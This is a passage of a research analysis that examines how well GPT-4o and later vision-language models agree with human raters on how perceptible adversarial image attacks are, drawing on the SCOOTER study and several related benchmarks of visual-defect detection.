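Spearman's rank correlation summarises this in one number, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. With d for the difference between an attack's two places and n for the number of attacks, it is

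ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

AdvPP has the same rank in both lists, four attacks differ by one rank, and DiffAttack differs by two. The squared differences add up to 8, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 48/210 ≈ 0.77.

This correlation is fairly high, but six attacks can be ranked in only 720 ways, and 37 of those rankings would have a correlation of at least 0.77 with the human one. If GPT-4o's ranking were unrelated to the human one, a match this good would still occur 5.1% of the time, or about 10% if equally strong negative correlations count too. We therefore can't rule out chance by the usual 5% standard.

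The correlation also depends on very small differences. GPT-4o's averages for NCF and DiffAttack were less than 0.01 points apart, well within the sampling error for DiffAttack alone. If their order had been reversed, the correlation would have been 0.89 and the two-sided p-value 0.03. Neither figure supports a strong conclusion.

The ordinary correlation, which uses average ratings instead of ranks, is higher at 0.94. This is partly because GPT-4o and the human judges both rated AdvPP far above the other attacks. Without AdvPP, the correlation over the remaining five attacks is 0.82. These results suggest that GPT-4o can separate the most convincing attacks from the crudest, but can't determine the order of attacks with similar ratings.

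### Overall accuracy hides the worst result

GPT-4o correctly gave negative ratings to about 5,831 of the 6,924 altered images, an overall accuracy of 84%. This figure reveals almost nothing about its accuracy on AdvPP, which supplied only 241 of the images, or 3.5%. If GPT-4o had misjudged every AdvPP image, its overall accuracy would have been 83%, and if it had judged them all correctly, 87%.

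NCF supplied 40% of the images and was also the attack on which GPT-4o did best. This is partly because an attack contributes an image only when it fools the victim model, and the attacks that fool it most often tend to be the most visible. Pooling the images therefore gives the most weight to an attack that is easy to judge. Giving each attack equal weight lowers the accuracy to 76%, which is a fairer summary but still not very informative, because it averages accuracies as different as 95% and 29%.

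Anyone testing a new attack needs to know how accurate GPT-4o is on attacks that are hard to see. There is little evidence on this, because AdvPP is the only one of the six attacks that people found even moderately convincing. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's accuracy on the 241 AdvPP images is about 24% to 35%, so sampling error does not explain the low score.

### Verdict: the sign of the mean or the rating gap

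The simplest way to classify an attack from GPT-4o's ratings is by the sign of their average. A negative average means the attack's images look modified, and a positive one means they look real. By this rule, GPT-4o agrees with people on five attacks but disagrees on AdvPP, whose images look real to GPT-4o and modified to people.

The rating gap gives a different answer. It compares the altered images with real photographs rated by the same judge:

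| Attack | Human rating gap | GPT-4o rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 1.98 | 2.71 |
| cAdv | 2.59 | 3.22 |
| NCF | 2.72 | 3.31 |
| DiffAttack | 2.39 | 3.32 |
| AdvPP | 1.11 | 1.31 |
| ACA | 1.87 | 2.44 |

GPT-4o's gap for AdvPP is 1.81 − 0.50 = 1.31. If each image is treated as an independent observation, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 1.1 to 1.5, far above the 0.2 margin. GPT-4o would therefore reject AdvPP as well, and its gap was larger than the human one for all six attacks. Its average of 0.50 for AdvPP is low for a judge that rates nearly nine in ten real photographs "definitely real", even though it looks lenient on its own.

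Moving the cut-off for single images has a similar effect. If every rating below +2 counted as a sign of modification, GPT-4o would flag between 54% and 70% of the AdvPP images instead of 29%. False alarms would also rise, to about 11% or 12% of the real photographs. So part of GPT-4o's poor accuracy on AdvPP comes from placing the cut-off at zero. But it rated at least 30% of these images "definitely real", and no cut-off can recover those.

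The agreement on all six verdicts is weaker evidence than it seems, because people rejected every attack and a judge that rejected everything would have agreed just as often. To test whether GPT-4o's rating gap can be used to recognise an imperceptible attack, researchers would need an attack that people accept, and Fazlija and colleagues didn't find one. They also didn't test any attack with a human gap between 0.2 and 1, where the verdict would be harder.

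GPT-4o's average rating for real photographs is only 0.19 below the maximum, so no set of altered images could average 0.2 above it. The half of the equivalence test that checks whether altered images look more real than real ones by that 0.2 margin therefore could not fail on the observed averages. Only the other half, which checks whether altered images look less real by the same margin, could fail.

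### What the averages can't show

All of these comparisons use averages over whole attacks, and Fazlija and colleagues don't report whether GPT-4o and people agreed on individual images. Two judges can have the same average and still disagree about every image. For example, if one judge rates half of an attack's images −2 and the other half 0, and a second judge does the reverse, both average −1.

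A researcher who wants to evaluate an attack overall may only need a reliable average rating, but one who wants to remove the least convincing images from a dataset needs a judge that picks out the same images as people do.

Fazlija and colleagues have released the human ratings for each image together with GPT-4o's, so this comparison is possible with existing data. It would work better for AdvPP than for NCF. The 50 participants in the AdvPP study gave 2,500 ratings to 241 altered images, or about ten per image, which is enough for a reasonably stable average. NCF's images averaged about one rating each, and many received none, so low agreement on NCF could reflect the quirks of individual raters. AdvPP is also the attack for which image-level agreement would be most informative.

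The paper doesn't report repeated runs either. A VLM can give different answers to the same request, so without a second run nobody can tell how much of the spread in the AdvPP ratings comes from the images and how much from GPT-4o. This random variation would mostly cancel out in an average over hundreds of images, but it could change the rating of a single image.

Fazlija and colleagues also used only one prompt. They acknowledge that the quality of their instructions affects both the VLM's ratings and the human ones, but they don't test other wordings. Including example images in the prompt, or stating that about half the images were altered, might have changed GPT-4o's average rating for real photographs, for AdvPP, or for both. They also tested no other VLM, so we can't tell whether the two weak results are specific to GPT-4o.

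### How Fazlija and colleagues describe the result

The abstract of the first version, from July 2025, already describes GPT-4o as a "preliminary test" for imperceptibility that consistently detects adversarial examples from only four of the six attacks. Fazlija and colleagues don't define "consistently", but GPT-4o's accuracy was between 89% and 95% for those four attacks and much lower for the other two, at 61% for ACA and 29% for AdvPP.

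The body of the first version is less consistent in tone. It describes GPT-4o's ratings as a rough first approximation of an attack's imperceptibility, but soon afterwards presents GPT-4o as an example of how even sophisticated systems struggle to detect adversarial examples. The abstract goes further and concludes that automated vision systems "do not align with human perception". This conclusion fits the victim model and, as far as the paper tests them, the image-quality metrics, but it is too broad for GPT-4o, whose average ratings were within 0.3 points of the human averages on four attacks.

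On their project page, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues call GPT-4o a "first litmus test" and say that human evaluation is "still essential". These results don't support calling it a litmus test, which normally gives a dependable yes or no. In this experiment, when GPT-4o's average rating was strongly negative, the human average was too, but a positive average from GPT-4o did not mean that people would accept the images.

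The later revision keeps GPT-4o as a preliminary screen, so the versions differ mostly in emphasis. The first version's conclusion presented the human study as a replacement for casual "looks fine" judgements and poorly aligned metrics. The revised conclusion drops that contrast and emphasizes the study's design more. Both versions propose using the human ratings to develop an automatic measure that matches human judgements more closely.

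## Which attacks did GPT-4o misjudge, and what might explain it?

GPT-4o mostly agreed with people about the three colour attacks and DiffAttack, which tends to leave unnaturally smooth surfaces. It was too lenient on AdvPP, which sharpens edges and deforms background objects, and on ACA, which produces a new picture with a simplified main object.

Both of these attacks use a diffusion generator, but so does DiffAttack, and GPT-4o gave negative ratings to 89% of DiffAttack's images, about the same share as for SemAdv and cAdv. This rules out the explanation that GPT-4o recognises false colours but not generated images.

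GPT-4o may have missed AdvPP because it was among the attacks people found hardest to see, but that doesn't explain why GPT-4o missed ACA. People found ACA about as visible as SemAdv, with rating gaps of 1.87 and 1.98, yet GPT-4o's accuracy was 61% on ACA and 89% on SemAdv.

The kind of trace an attack leaves fits the results better. A viewer can notice a colour cast or a plastic-looking surface without working out what the picture shows, but has to know what the object should look like to notice a bent fence or an animal with too little detail. This grouping is tentative, because it was made after the results were known and covers only six attacks. It also relies on Fazlija and colleagues' general descriptions, not on a count of the flaws in each image. AdvPP's sharpened edges don't fit it well, since a viewer should be able to notice them without understanding the scene.

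### Confident ratings in both directions

GPT-4o's ratings varied widely for both AdvPP and ACA, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 for each attack, out of a possible 2. If it had always answered "unsure", the standard deviation would have been 0.

By the calculation used earlier for AdvPP, GPT-4o must have rated between 41% and 47% of ACA's images "definitely modified", between 7% and 20% "definitely real" and at most 19% "unsure". It rated between 72% and 74% of DiffAttack's images "definitely modified".

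GPT-4o confidently rejected some images from an attack and confidently accepted others from the same attack. Part of this split may be random variation between requests. The rest would have to come from differences between the images. For example, a deformation may be obvious on a face but easy to miss on leaves. To check this, people could mark the flaws in the AdvPP images that GPT-4o rated −2 and in those that it rated +2.

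### The wording of the prompt

The prompt lists seven kinds of modification, four of which involve colours or filters. The only signs of altered shapes it names are "unusually sharp edges" and "unusual lines". It doesn't mention deformed objects or missing detail. It also tells GPT-4o to expect low quality and odd indoor colours in real photographs, which might lead the model to mistake signs of modification for ordinary flaws.

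There is some evidence that such wording matters. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) asked VLMs whether they could detect a difference between paired images. All four models in one comparison detected smaller changes when the question named the type of distortion. The smallest change they detected fell by an average of 38.4% for blur and 68.1% for banding (visible steps in a smooth gradient).

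But the prompt's wording doesn't match the pattern of failures. The prompt mentions the sharp edges typical of AdvPP, which GPT-4o often missed, but not the smooth surfaces typical of DiffAttack, which it usually rejected. People read nearly the same instructions, so the wording could explain the difference between their judgments and GPT-4o's only if GPT-4o gave parts of it more weight than they did.

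An experiment could settle this by comparing four versions of the prompt, one with cues about deformed or simplified objects, one with the warnings about quality, one with both, and one with neither. Rating all the AdvPP and ACA images and all the real photographs would cost about $7.40 per version at June 2025 prices. The real photographs are necessary because a prompt that made GPT-4o more likely to judge any image as altered would also raise its accuracy on altered images.

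### Seeing one image at a time

Unlike GPT-4o, participants saw many images from the same attack and could go back to earlier ones, which may have helped them recognise its traces. This fits the pattern fairly well, because a green face looks wrong on its own, while a slightly sharp edge may be noticeable only when compared with normal edges.

The surrounding images could explain roughly a third or more of the 1.02-point difference between people's and GPT-4o's ratings of AdvPP's images. Real photographs averaged 0.97 across the SemAdv, cAdv, NCF and DiffAttack studies, but only 0.59 in the AdvPP study. Suppose the AdvPP participants were more suspicious, and this lowered their ratings of altered images by the same 0.38 points. Without the extra suspicion, they would have rated AdvPP's images about −0.14 instead of −0.52. For ACA, the same calculation explains 0.25 of the 0.53-point difference.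 Nobody has tested whether suspicion lowers both kinds of rating equally, so these figures only show that the effect could be large.

Researchers could test this directly by giving GPT-4o a participant's whole sequence of images in one conversation. A long conversation might affect a model in other ways, so they should also recruit people who each rate only one image. If those people were as lenient on AdvPP as GPT-4o, the lack of comparison would be the likely cause of its leniency.

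### Training without pictures

The example pairs shown to participants included one with sharpened edges, which are also typical of AdvPP. GPT-4o had only a written description.

The comprehension check then excluded 23 people from the AdvPP study and 28 from the ACA study. The human averages therefore come from people who had seen examples and shown that they could apply them. Including people with lower scores hardly changed the averages for cAdv, but training probably matters less for cAdv than for AdvPP because cAdv's patches of colour are so obvious.

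Lack of training is a weaker explanation for ACA, because the training examples covered filters, noise, colour changes, sharpening and subtle edits, but not a picture redrawn with less detail. Researchers could add the same example pairs to the prompt and see whether the ratings of each attack change. They could also give GPT-4o the comprehension check. If GPT-4o failed, the study would be comparing trained people with a judge that it would have excluded.

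### Answering with only a number

GPT-4o's answers were three tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), so it couldn't write down what it saw before choosing a rating. A model that first had to describe the background, lettering and edges might find more flaws. Participants spent longer on each image in the AdvPP and ACA studies, which suggests these attacks require closer inspection.

GPT-4o judged four attacks with high accuracy while answering with only a number, so the answer format can't fully explain its misjudgments. Chen and colleagues asked for an analysis with each answer, but their experiment doesn't show whether writing one helps, because the "yes" or "no" comes before the analysis and can't be influenced by it.

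A better test would ask GPT-4o to list visible flaws before it gives a rating. The test would again need real photographs, because a model asked to list flaws may report some that aren't there.

### How small a change can a VLM detect?

A VLM's image encoder converts a picture into numbers that the language model can process. Many encoders resize the picture, cut it into square patches and summarise each patch, and these steps may remove the fine detail that would reveal an attack. OpenAI has not published the design of GPT-4o's encoder, so outsiders have to infer from the model's answers what the encoder preserves.

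Chen and colleagues measured this for GPT-4o and 19 other VLMs. They made up to 100 increasingly distorted versions of each photograph and showed the model the original with one distorted version at a time. The threshold was the first level at which it reported a difference, provided that it also did so at the next two levels. Twelve people with normal vision supplied human thresholds in a laboratory. The levels run from 1 to 50, or to 100 for JPEG compression, and a lower threshold means greater sensitivity:

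| Distortion | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| Noise | 2.24 | 7.76 |
| Contrast | 3.42 | 14.96 |
| Colour saturation | 4.18 | 9.69 |
| Brightness | 8.91 | 20.26 |
| JPEG compression | 52.68 | 41.28 |

GPT-4o was much less sensitive than people to noise and to changes in contrast, colour and brightness, but more sensitive to JPEG compression. Its threshold for blur matched people's, but both were close to the lowest level tested, so the experiment doesn't show which would detect a weaker blur.

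Some of GPT-4o's disadvantage may also come from the difference in procedure. People's threshold was the level at which they could see the image flicker, while GPT-4o compared two still pictures, and flicker tends to make small differences easier to notice.

The noise result is relevant to norm-bounded attacks. Chen and colleagues also report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) at each threshold, which depends on the root-mean-square difference (RMSE) between the pixel values of the two images:

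PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / RMSE)

The PSNR was 41.22 dB at the human threshold and 30.56 dB at GPT-4o's, which correspond to RMSEs of about 2.2 and 7.6 on the scale from 0 to 255. An attack with a budget of 8/255 has an RMSE of at most 8, reached only if it changes every value by the full amount. If adversarial noise were as visible as random noise, GPT-4o would barely detect such an attack even with the original for comparison, while people would detect it easily. But adversarial noise is not random, so that assumption may be wrong.

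These thresholds don't directly explain the SCOOTER results. GPT-4o was less sensitive than people to colour, yet it recognised most images from the colour attacks, probably because those attacks change colour by far more than either threshold. Chen and colleagues also didn't test sharpened edges or deformed backgrounds.

### Is the encoder responsible?

One of Chen and colleagues' experiments does point to the encoder. They reduced the contrast of 50 photographs and compared the encoder's summaries of the original and altered versions. In the four encoders they tested, the summary at level 10 was slightly closer to the original's than the summary at level 5 was. People could see the change from about level 6. These encoders come from open models, so GPT-4o's may behave differently.

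Other results suggest that the language model matters too. Three versions of the model Qwen2-VL have the same encoder but language models of different sizes. The noise threshold was 34.68 for the smallest version, 10.62 for the middle one and 7.29 for the largest. If the encoder had removed the noise, a larger language model could not have recovered it. But the two smaller versions often gave incomplete answers, which count as failures to detect a difference and may partly explain their higher thresholds.

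Some VLMs respond to finer patterns than people can see. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) gave images of faint noise to eight open models and asked whether each image contained a pattern. They varied the noise's contrast and coarseness, found the contrast at which each model answered "yes" half the time, and compared the results with a standard curve of human sensitivity.

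Correlation with the human curve ranged from 0.31 to 0.86, but no model matched both the curve's shape and its overall level. Most models were less sensitive than people to coarse patterns. Some were more sensitive to fine ones, which is evidence against the idea that encoders always lose fine detail.

But the apparent sensitivity to fine patterns could partly be a tendency to say "yes". Hernández-Cámara and colleagues fitted the formula P(c) = 1 − e^(−(c/α)^β), where P is the probability of a "yes" at contrast c, and α and β set the position and steepness of the curve. P is 0 at zero contrast, so the formula assumes that the model never reports a pattern in a blank image. A model that often did so would seem more sensitive than it was. Reporting a flag rate without a false-alarm rate has the same problem. The answers also depended on the wording of the question, especially in the InternVL2.5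 models.

Models do worse on tests that ask them to name a distortion. In *DistortBench* (2026), which covers 27 types of distortion, three people rated a sample of 256 images. By majority vote, they identified the excessive smoothing left by noise removal in 83.3% of cases, while VLMs did so in 26.2% on average. *Investigate the Low-level Visual Perception in Vision-Language based Image Quality Assessment* (2025) reports that some VLM-based systems for rating image quality named the type of distortion with 9.05% accuracy. One described a visibly compressed image as having no specific distortion.

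GPT-4o usually rejected DiffAttack's images, although the *DistortBench* result suggests that their smooth surfaces should have been hard for it. This may be because a model can detect that something is wrong without being able to name it, because the 26.2% is an average over many models, or because DiffAttack also damages written text. A model's failure to name a distortion is therefore weak evidence of how it will rate an image's realness.

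The findings of *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) fit the pattern better. The study gave three leading VLMs 51 clinical vision tests with known results for healthy adults. The models did well at straightforward object recognition but had widespread deficits in more basic visual abilities. A model with this profile might recognise a fence without detecting that it bends in an impossible way. The tests didn't involve adversarial images, though, so the connection to AdvPP and ACA is speculative.

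Resizing probably doesn't explain the AdvPP result. With the settings that Fazlija and colleagues used, AdvPP produces 256 × 256 pixel images, while the real photographs mostly kept their original size. The open-model encoders that Chen and colleagues describe accept inputs 224 to 512 pixels wide, so an encoder like these would shrink an AdvPP image very little or not at all. Dividing the image into patches could still lose detail.

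To test this, researchers could enlarge the parts of AdvPP images that people find suspicious and ask GPT-4o to rate them separately. They should first shrink the real photographs to 256 × 256 pixels and take similar crops, so that GPT-4o can't identify the altered images by their low resolution. If GPT-4o rejected the altered crops but accepted the full images, loss of detail would be a good explanation.

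### Generated images that look natural to a model

GPT-4o may have been lenient on ACA because the attack's images are effectively new pictures from the diffusion generator Stable Diffusion. A diffusion generator learns to reproduce the typical appearance of its training images. A VLM also learns from a large collection of images, so it may treat anything with that appearance as natural. ACA's images lack detail, but their colours and lighting may still be consistent.

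The main objection is again DiffAttack, whose images also come from a generator. The explanation holds only if DiffAttack makes images look less natural than ACA and AdvPP do, and nobody has measured this for GPT-4o.

The best test would be to run ordinary photographs through each attack's generator without trying to fool a classifier, and ask people and GPT-4o to rate the results. If GPT-4o accepted these reconstructions and people rejected them, the generator would explain the disagreement. If both accepted them, the cause would have to be the adversarial changes.

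The attacks may also have fooled GPT-4o's vision as well as the victim model, though results on other classifiers make this unlikely for AdvPP. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 99% of the original photographs, 85% of the AdvPP images, 53% of the DiffAttack images and 27% of the ACA images. If GPT-4o were more lenient towards images that fool other models, it should have rated DiffAttack higher than AdvPP, but DiffAttack's average was two points lower.

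### The missing test of an invisible attack

Fazlija and colleagues didn't give GPT-4o any norm-bounded images or ask it to rate the seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, although they have human ratings for that attack. People could see the changes made by all seven attacks, so the experiment can show how often GPT-4o misses visible changes, but not whether it would flag changes that people miss.

This second error would make GPT-4o reject an attack that is imperceptible under SCOOTER's definition. A substitute for human raters should ignore traces that people can't see, even though an automatic detector is supposed to find them.

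The indirect evidence is mixed. GPT-4o needed more noise than people did to report a difference, but it detected milder JPEG compression. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) show that a VLM can react to an attack without reporting it. They measured how strongly an image matched various general descriptions in CLIP-style models, which score how well pictures and texts fit together. A small classifier trained on these scores could help identify adversarial images. The VLM's responses therefore contained information about the attack, but it took a specially trained classifier to use it. A VLM asked only for a realness rating might not use that information.

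A direct test would start with norm-bounded attacks at several budgets, for example from 1/255 to 16/255. People would rate the images under the SCOOTER procedure until one budget passed the equivalence test. GPT-4o would then rate the same images, along with the unaltered photographs and copies with random noise of the same size. The copies should include both coarse and fine noise, because Hernández-Cámara and colleagues found that sensitivity varies with the coarseness of the pattern.

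If GPT-4o rated the adversarial images lower than the unaltered photographs, it would be responding to something that people can't see. Equally low ratings for the copies with random noise would suggest a general sensitivity to noise, while normal ratings for those copies would suggest that GPT-4o was reacting to the adversarial pattern itself.

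## Do newer models notice visual flaws as people do?

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may not share its leniency towards AdvPP and ACA. A direct test would have later models and human raters judge the same adversarial images. Two studies from 2026 do something like this, but neither uses SCOOTER's images or has nearly as many ratings. There is more evidence on a related question, whether VLMs notice flaws in AI-generated images.

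### Later models rating adversarial images

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Clouds to Hallucinations*, describe an attack that draws cloud and haze over aerial photographs. It targets systems that look up text about a picture before answering questions, making them retrieve descriptions of bad weather. The team showed one altered image to 30 people and 39 VLMs and asked whether the clouds looked artificial or fully natural. Twenty-one people (70%) called them artificial, compared with 19 (51%) of the 37 models that gave a usable answer.

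The difference is in the same direction as GPT-4o's leniency, but it is weak evidence. Even a simple test that treats all 67 votes as independent gives a p-value of about 0.12, and the votes were probably not independent. All four of ByteDance's Seed models called the clouds artificial, while three of the four Grok models called them natural. The result also comes from a single picture, and another cloud might have reversed it.

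Newer models and models that reason before answering did not answer more like people either. Mistral Medium 3 called the clouds artificial, but its successor, 3.1, called them natural. Grok changed from natural in version 4.1 Fast to artificial in 4.3. The panel included three sizes of Qwen3-VL, each in one variant that reasons before answering and one that does not. At the smallest size, both variants called the clouds artificial. At the middle size only the reasoning variant did, and at the largest only the non-reasoning one did. The panel had no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

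Han and colleagues didn't include a photograph with real clouds, so they couldn't measure the false-alarm rate. People who distrust any hazy aerial picture would have produced the same 70%.

The other study, *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), used a much newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Its attack overlays a familiar logo on matching visible-light and infrared images, then recolours the logo's interior, keeping the outline, until a classifier gives both images the same wrong label. Human raters and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored these logos as more natural than the patches from competing attacks in both kinds of image. The written results don't give the number of raters or any measure of how closely the two sets of scores agree.

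A model can agree with people about which method ranks first and still rate images much more leniently. GPT-4o also agreed with people that AdvPP was the most convincing of SCOOTER's six attacks, but it rated AdvPP's images about a point higher than they did. The logo comparison may also have been easy, because a recognisable logo is likely to look more natural than a patch that doesn't imitate anything. And a viewer can find a logo natural while still seeing that someone has added it.

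### Ratings of visible artefacts

For a larger comparison, we have to look beyond adversarial images. *ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 image generators and editors. Three annotators and Gemini-2.5-Flash, a 2025 Google model, each rated every picture from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The artefact criterion covers visual defects such as warped edges, extra limbs, unnatural eyes and garbled text.

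For a fair comparison, the team compared each annotator with the mean of the other two, and Gemini with the mean of two annotators. The table shows the rank correlations and Gemini's average deviation from the human score, with all ratings rescaled to 0–1.

| Criterion | Person with people | Gemini with people | Gemini's deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt relevance | 0.67 | 0.70 | −0.07 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.55 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
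| Content coherence | 0.50 | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Artefacts | 0.64 | 0.59 | +0.06 |

Artefacts were the only criterion on which Gemini agreed with people less than people agreed with one another. Gemini scored artefacts more generously than people did but scored the other three criteria slightly more harshly, so a general tendency to give high scores can't explain its leniency about defects.

The leniency of 0.06 is small, about a quarter of a step on the annotators' scale, where one step is 0.25 after rescaling. On SCOOTER's scale it would be 0.24 points, compared with GPT-4o's 1.02 for AdvPP. But 0.06 is an average over all pictures, including those with hardly any defects, where a judge has little room to be too generous, so the leniency on badly flawed pictures could be larger.

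Matching one annotator is also a lower standard than matching a panel. Suppose that the annotators' individual quirks are independent, and write r for the correlation between any two of them. The correlation of one annotator with the mean of two others is then

r / √((1 + r)/2)

For artefacts this equals 0.64, which gives r ≈ 0.57. A single annotator's correlation with the average of a very large panel would then be √r ≈ 0.75, and Gemini's would be 0.59 / √(2r/(1 + r)) ≈ 0.69. The formulas are only approximate for rank correlations, but they suggest that Gemini judged artefacts slightly worse than a typical annotator. The same calculation for prompt relevance puts Gemini slightly ahead, at 0.81 compared with 0.77.

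Gemini agreed with people much less about pictures from the best generator. When generators worked from text alone, Gemini's overall scores had a correlation with human scores of 0.70 to 0.81 for nine of the ten generators, but 0.39 for the tenth, GPT-Image-1. People gave GPT-Image-1's pictures an average of 0.91 out of 1, with little variation, and when most pictures are good, small disagreements have a large effect on their order. The annotators also agreed less with one another about these pictures. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance agreement, was 0.52, compared with 0.67 to 0.78 for the other generators. Images from a subtle attack like AdvPP could be hard to rank for the same reason, since the flaws that separate one image from another are small.

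Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues conclude that VLMs approximate human rankings but fall short at identifying specific errors. Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second. The annotators marked the objects and regions that lowered their scores, but Gemini gave only scores, so the experiment did not test whether it could find the same defects. A follow-up could use the human markings to examine which kinds of defect Gemini failed to penalise.

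### Was GPT-4o an unusually weak judge?

GPT-4o seems to have been one of the better choices among models of its generation. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson compared it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Pixtral. More than 40 AI researchers rated on a five-step scale which of two generated pictures was better, both overall and on each of six attributes. GPT-4o had the highest kappa of the five models on all seven ratings.

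Even so, its agreement with people was low, with a kappa of 0.18 for the overall rating and 0.12 for artefacts. Kappa can understate agreement on a five-step scale, because in its usual form it treats "slightly better" and "much better" as a complete disagreement. The ordinary correlations were higher, at 0.46 and 0.35.

Parthasarathy and colleagues nevertheless describe the models as aligning well with humans overall, which is hard to accept given their own check on the raters. They compared some of the researchers' ratings with ratings from college students. Across attributes, kappa between the two groups ranged from 0.34 to 0.70 and the correlation from 0.75 to 0.88. GPT-4o agreed with people most on whether the picture contained the requested objects, with a kappa of 0.23 and a correlation of 0.50. If the two sets of figures are comparable, GPT-4o agreed with people less on its best attribute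 than the two groups agreed with each other on their worst.

Models and people can also give similar overall scores for different reasons. People's overall preference correlated strongly with every attribute except the presence of the requested objects, while Claude's correlated strongly with that attribute. GPT-4o's ratings of individual attributes were only very weakly correlated with one another, whereas people who noticed bad anatomy, for example, also tended to report artefacts. A VLM's overall quality score is therefore a poor guide to whether the model noticed a particular defect.

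### Shapes that can't exist

AdvPP deforms background objects, so a judge has to recognise when a shape is wrong. Parthasarathy and colleagues tested a simple version of this skill using human bodies rendered from a 3D model, half with joint angles in the normal range and half with impossible ones. A human evaluator classified 78.2% correctly. Guessing would give 50%, and GPT-4o scored 51.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 52.0% and the other three models between 47.7% and 51.2%. Even the best model the team trained on such material reached only 57.6%.

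The models often called valid poses impossible when the body was in motion, such as running or kicking a ball, so their errors were not due to leniency. Because they could barely tell valid poses from impossible ones, a different threshold would not have helped.

Asking the models to write down the joint angles before deciding didn't help either. The angles were reasonable, but accuracy was 46% for the Gemini and GPT models and 54% for Claude. This is some evidence against the idea that GPT-4o missed AdvPP's deformations only because it had to answer with a bare number, though estimating an angle on a plain rendered figure is quite different from finding a bent fence in a photograph.

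All of these models date from 2024. The best evidence on more recent ones comes from the Focus benchmark. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) used it to test GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5 as judges of other models' work. They generated pictures from 750 text prompts, then used an image editor to introduce one deliberate error at a time, such as a shadow that points towards the light or a glass that falls without breaking. Human annotators kept errors that were subtle but clear enough to deserve a lower score, and discarded the obvious ones.

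Khan and colleagues applied the same approach to written answers about images. Across more than 4,000 altered pictures and answers, the four judges often failed to react to the errors, in some cases to more than half of them. They did worse on pictures than on text. They failed most often on errors of fine visual detail, composition and physical plausibility, which resemble a deformed background more than a false colour.

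There is no human detection rate to compare with these failures. The annotators compared each altered picture with the original, whereas a VLM scoring one picture at a time had no original to refer to. People shown only the altered picture might also have missed some of the errors. Focus therefore shows that recent models overlook defects that people can recognise in a side-by-side comparison, but not that SCOOTER's participants would have caught those defects.

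### Noticing an error without lowering the score

Khan and colleagues also found cases in which a judge described the error in its explanation but didn't reflect it in the score. In these cases the model detected the defect but may have rated it too minor to matter, or the score may not follow from the explanation.

Similarly, GPT-4o may have detected flaws in some of the AdvPP images to which it gave top ratings. Newer models can write an explanation along with the score, which would at least let a researcher count such cases. But Khan and colleagues ran all four models at their highest reasoning setting and report that a larger reasoning budget did not consistently reduce the failures.

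The format of the question mattered more. The judges were least reliable when they scored one picture at a time, which is also how GPT-4o rated SCOOTER's images. They did best when they saw the good and flawed pictures together and had to choose between them, although they still made mistakes.

Part of this advantage may come from the way Khan and colleagues count failures. When a judge scores pictures one at a time, it fails if it gives the good and flawed versions the same score. On a coarse scale, it may notice a small defect but have no suitable lower score to give, while choosing directly between the two versions lets it act on a slight preference. But the count also favors single-picture scoring in one way, because a score that moves in the wrong direction isn't counted as a failure. The failure rates for the two formats therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

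Showing the original beside the altered image would probably make a VLM more sensitive to AdvPP, but the test would then use the side-by-side question instead of SCOOTER's.

### From flawed pictures to modified ones

The questions "Is this picture flawed?" and "Has someone modified this picture?" can have different answers. If an attack turns a grey sofa a believable green, the picture has been modified but has no flaw. An old photograph with a yellow tint and heavy compression is flawed, even if nobody has altered it since it was taken.

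A model that learns to penalise every defect might catch more of AdvPP's images but also reject more real photographs. The three studies of generated pictures can't show whether this happens, because people and models rated only generated or edited images in them, so there were no ordinary photographs for an overly strict judge to reject wrongly.

Some of the errors in Focus have no bearing on imperceptibility. If the prompt asks for a red car and the picture shows a blue one, a judge of image generators should lower the score, but a judge of realness should not. Good agreement on prompt relevance in ImagenWorld is also irrelevant, because a SCOOTER rater has no prompt to compare the picture with.

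What remains can be matched to the traces that Fazlija and colleagues describe:

| Trace | Nearest evidence from other models | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Deformed background objects (AdvPP) | Recent judges often missed implausible details in Focus; 2024 models failed the anatomy test | Fairly well, though the errors in Focus are deliberate changes to the scene and not side effects |
| Sharpened edges (AdvPP) | None of these studies isolates them | No evidence |
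| Abstract main object, sparse background (ACA) | Gemini was slightly lenient about artefacts in ImagenWorld | Partly, because people may read an abstract object as a style |
| Damaged text (DiffAttack) | Gemini penalised unreadable text too little | Well, but GPT-4o usually rejected DiffAttack's images anyway |

The case of damaged text is a reason not to infer too much from the matches. GPT-4o was not lenient towards DiffAttack, although ImagenWorld alone might have suggested that a VLM would be. A judge needs to notice only one of the several traces that an attack usually leaves.

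Studies of ordinary defects also can't show whether an attack has misled the VLM itself. AdvPP is unlikely to have done so, but newer attacks may target VLMs directly.

Four other models from 2024 shared GPT-4o's weakness at judging shapes and physical details. Leading models from early 2026 did too, though less severely, as far as the different tests can be compared. It is unknown whether these newer models would also give AdvPP a positive average, because one of the two studies with adversarial images used a single picture and the other reports only which attack came first.

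Researchers could test this without new human raters by giving a current model SCOOTER's 241 AdvPP images, 1,270 ACA images and 2,966 real photographs with the original prompt, then comparing its ratings with the existing human ones. The key measure would be d′, which separates a model's ability to tell adversarial images from real ones from its overall tendency to flag images. If a negative rating counts as a flag, GPT-4o's d′ was at least 1.2 for AdvPP and 2.0 for ACA. A newer model might flag 60% of the AdvPP images, compared with GPT-4o's 29%, but if it also flagged 17% of the real photographs, its d′ would still be about 1.2, which would show no improvement in detection.

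## Do image-quality metrics match human judgement any better?

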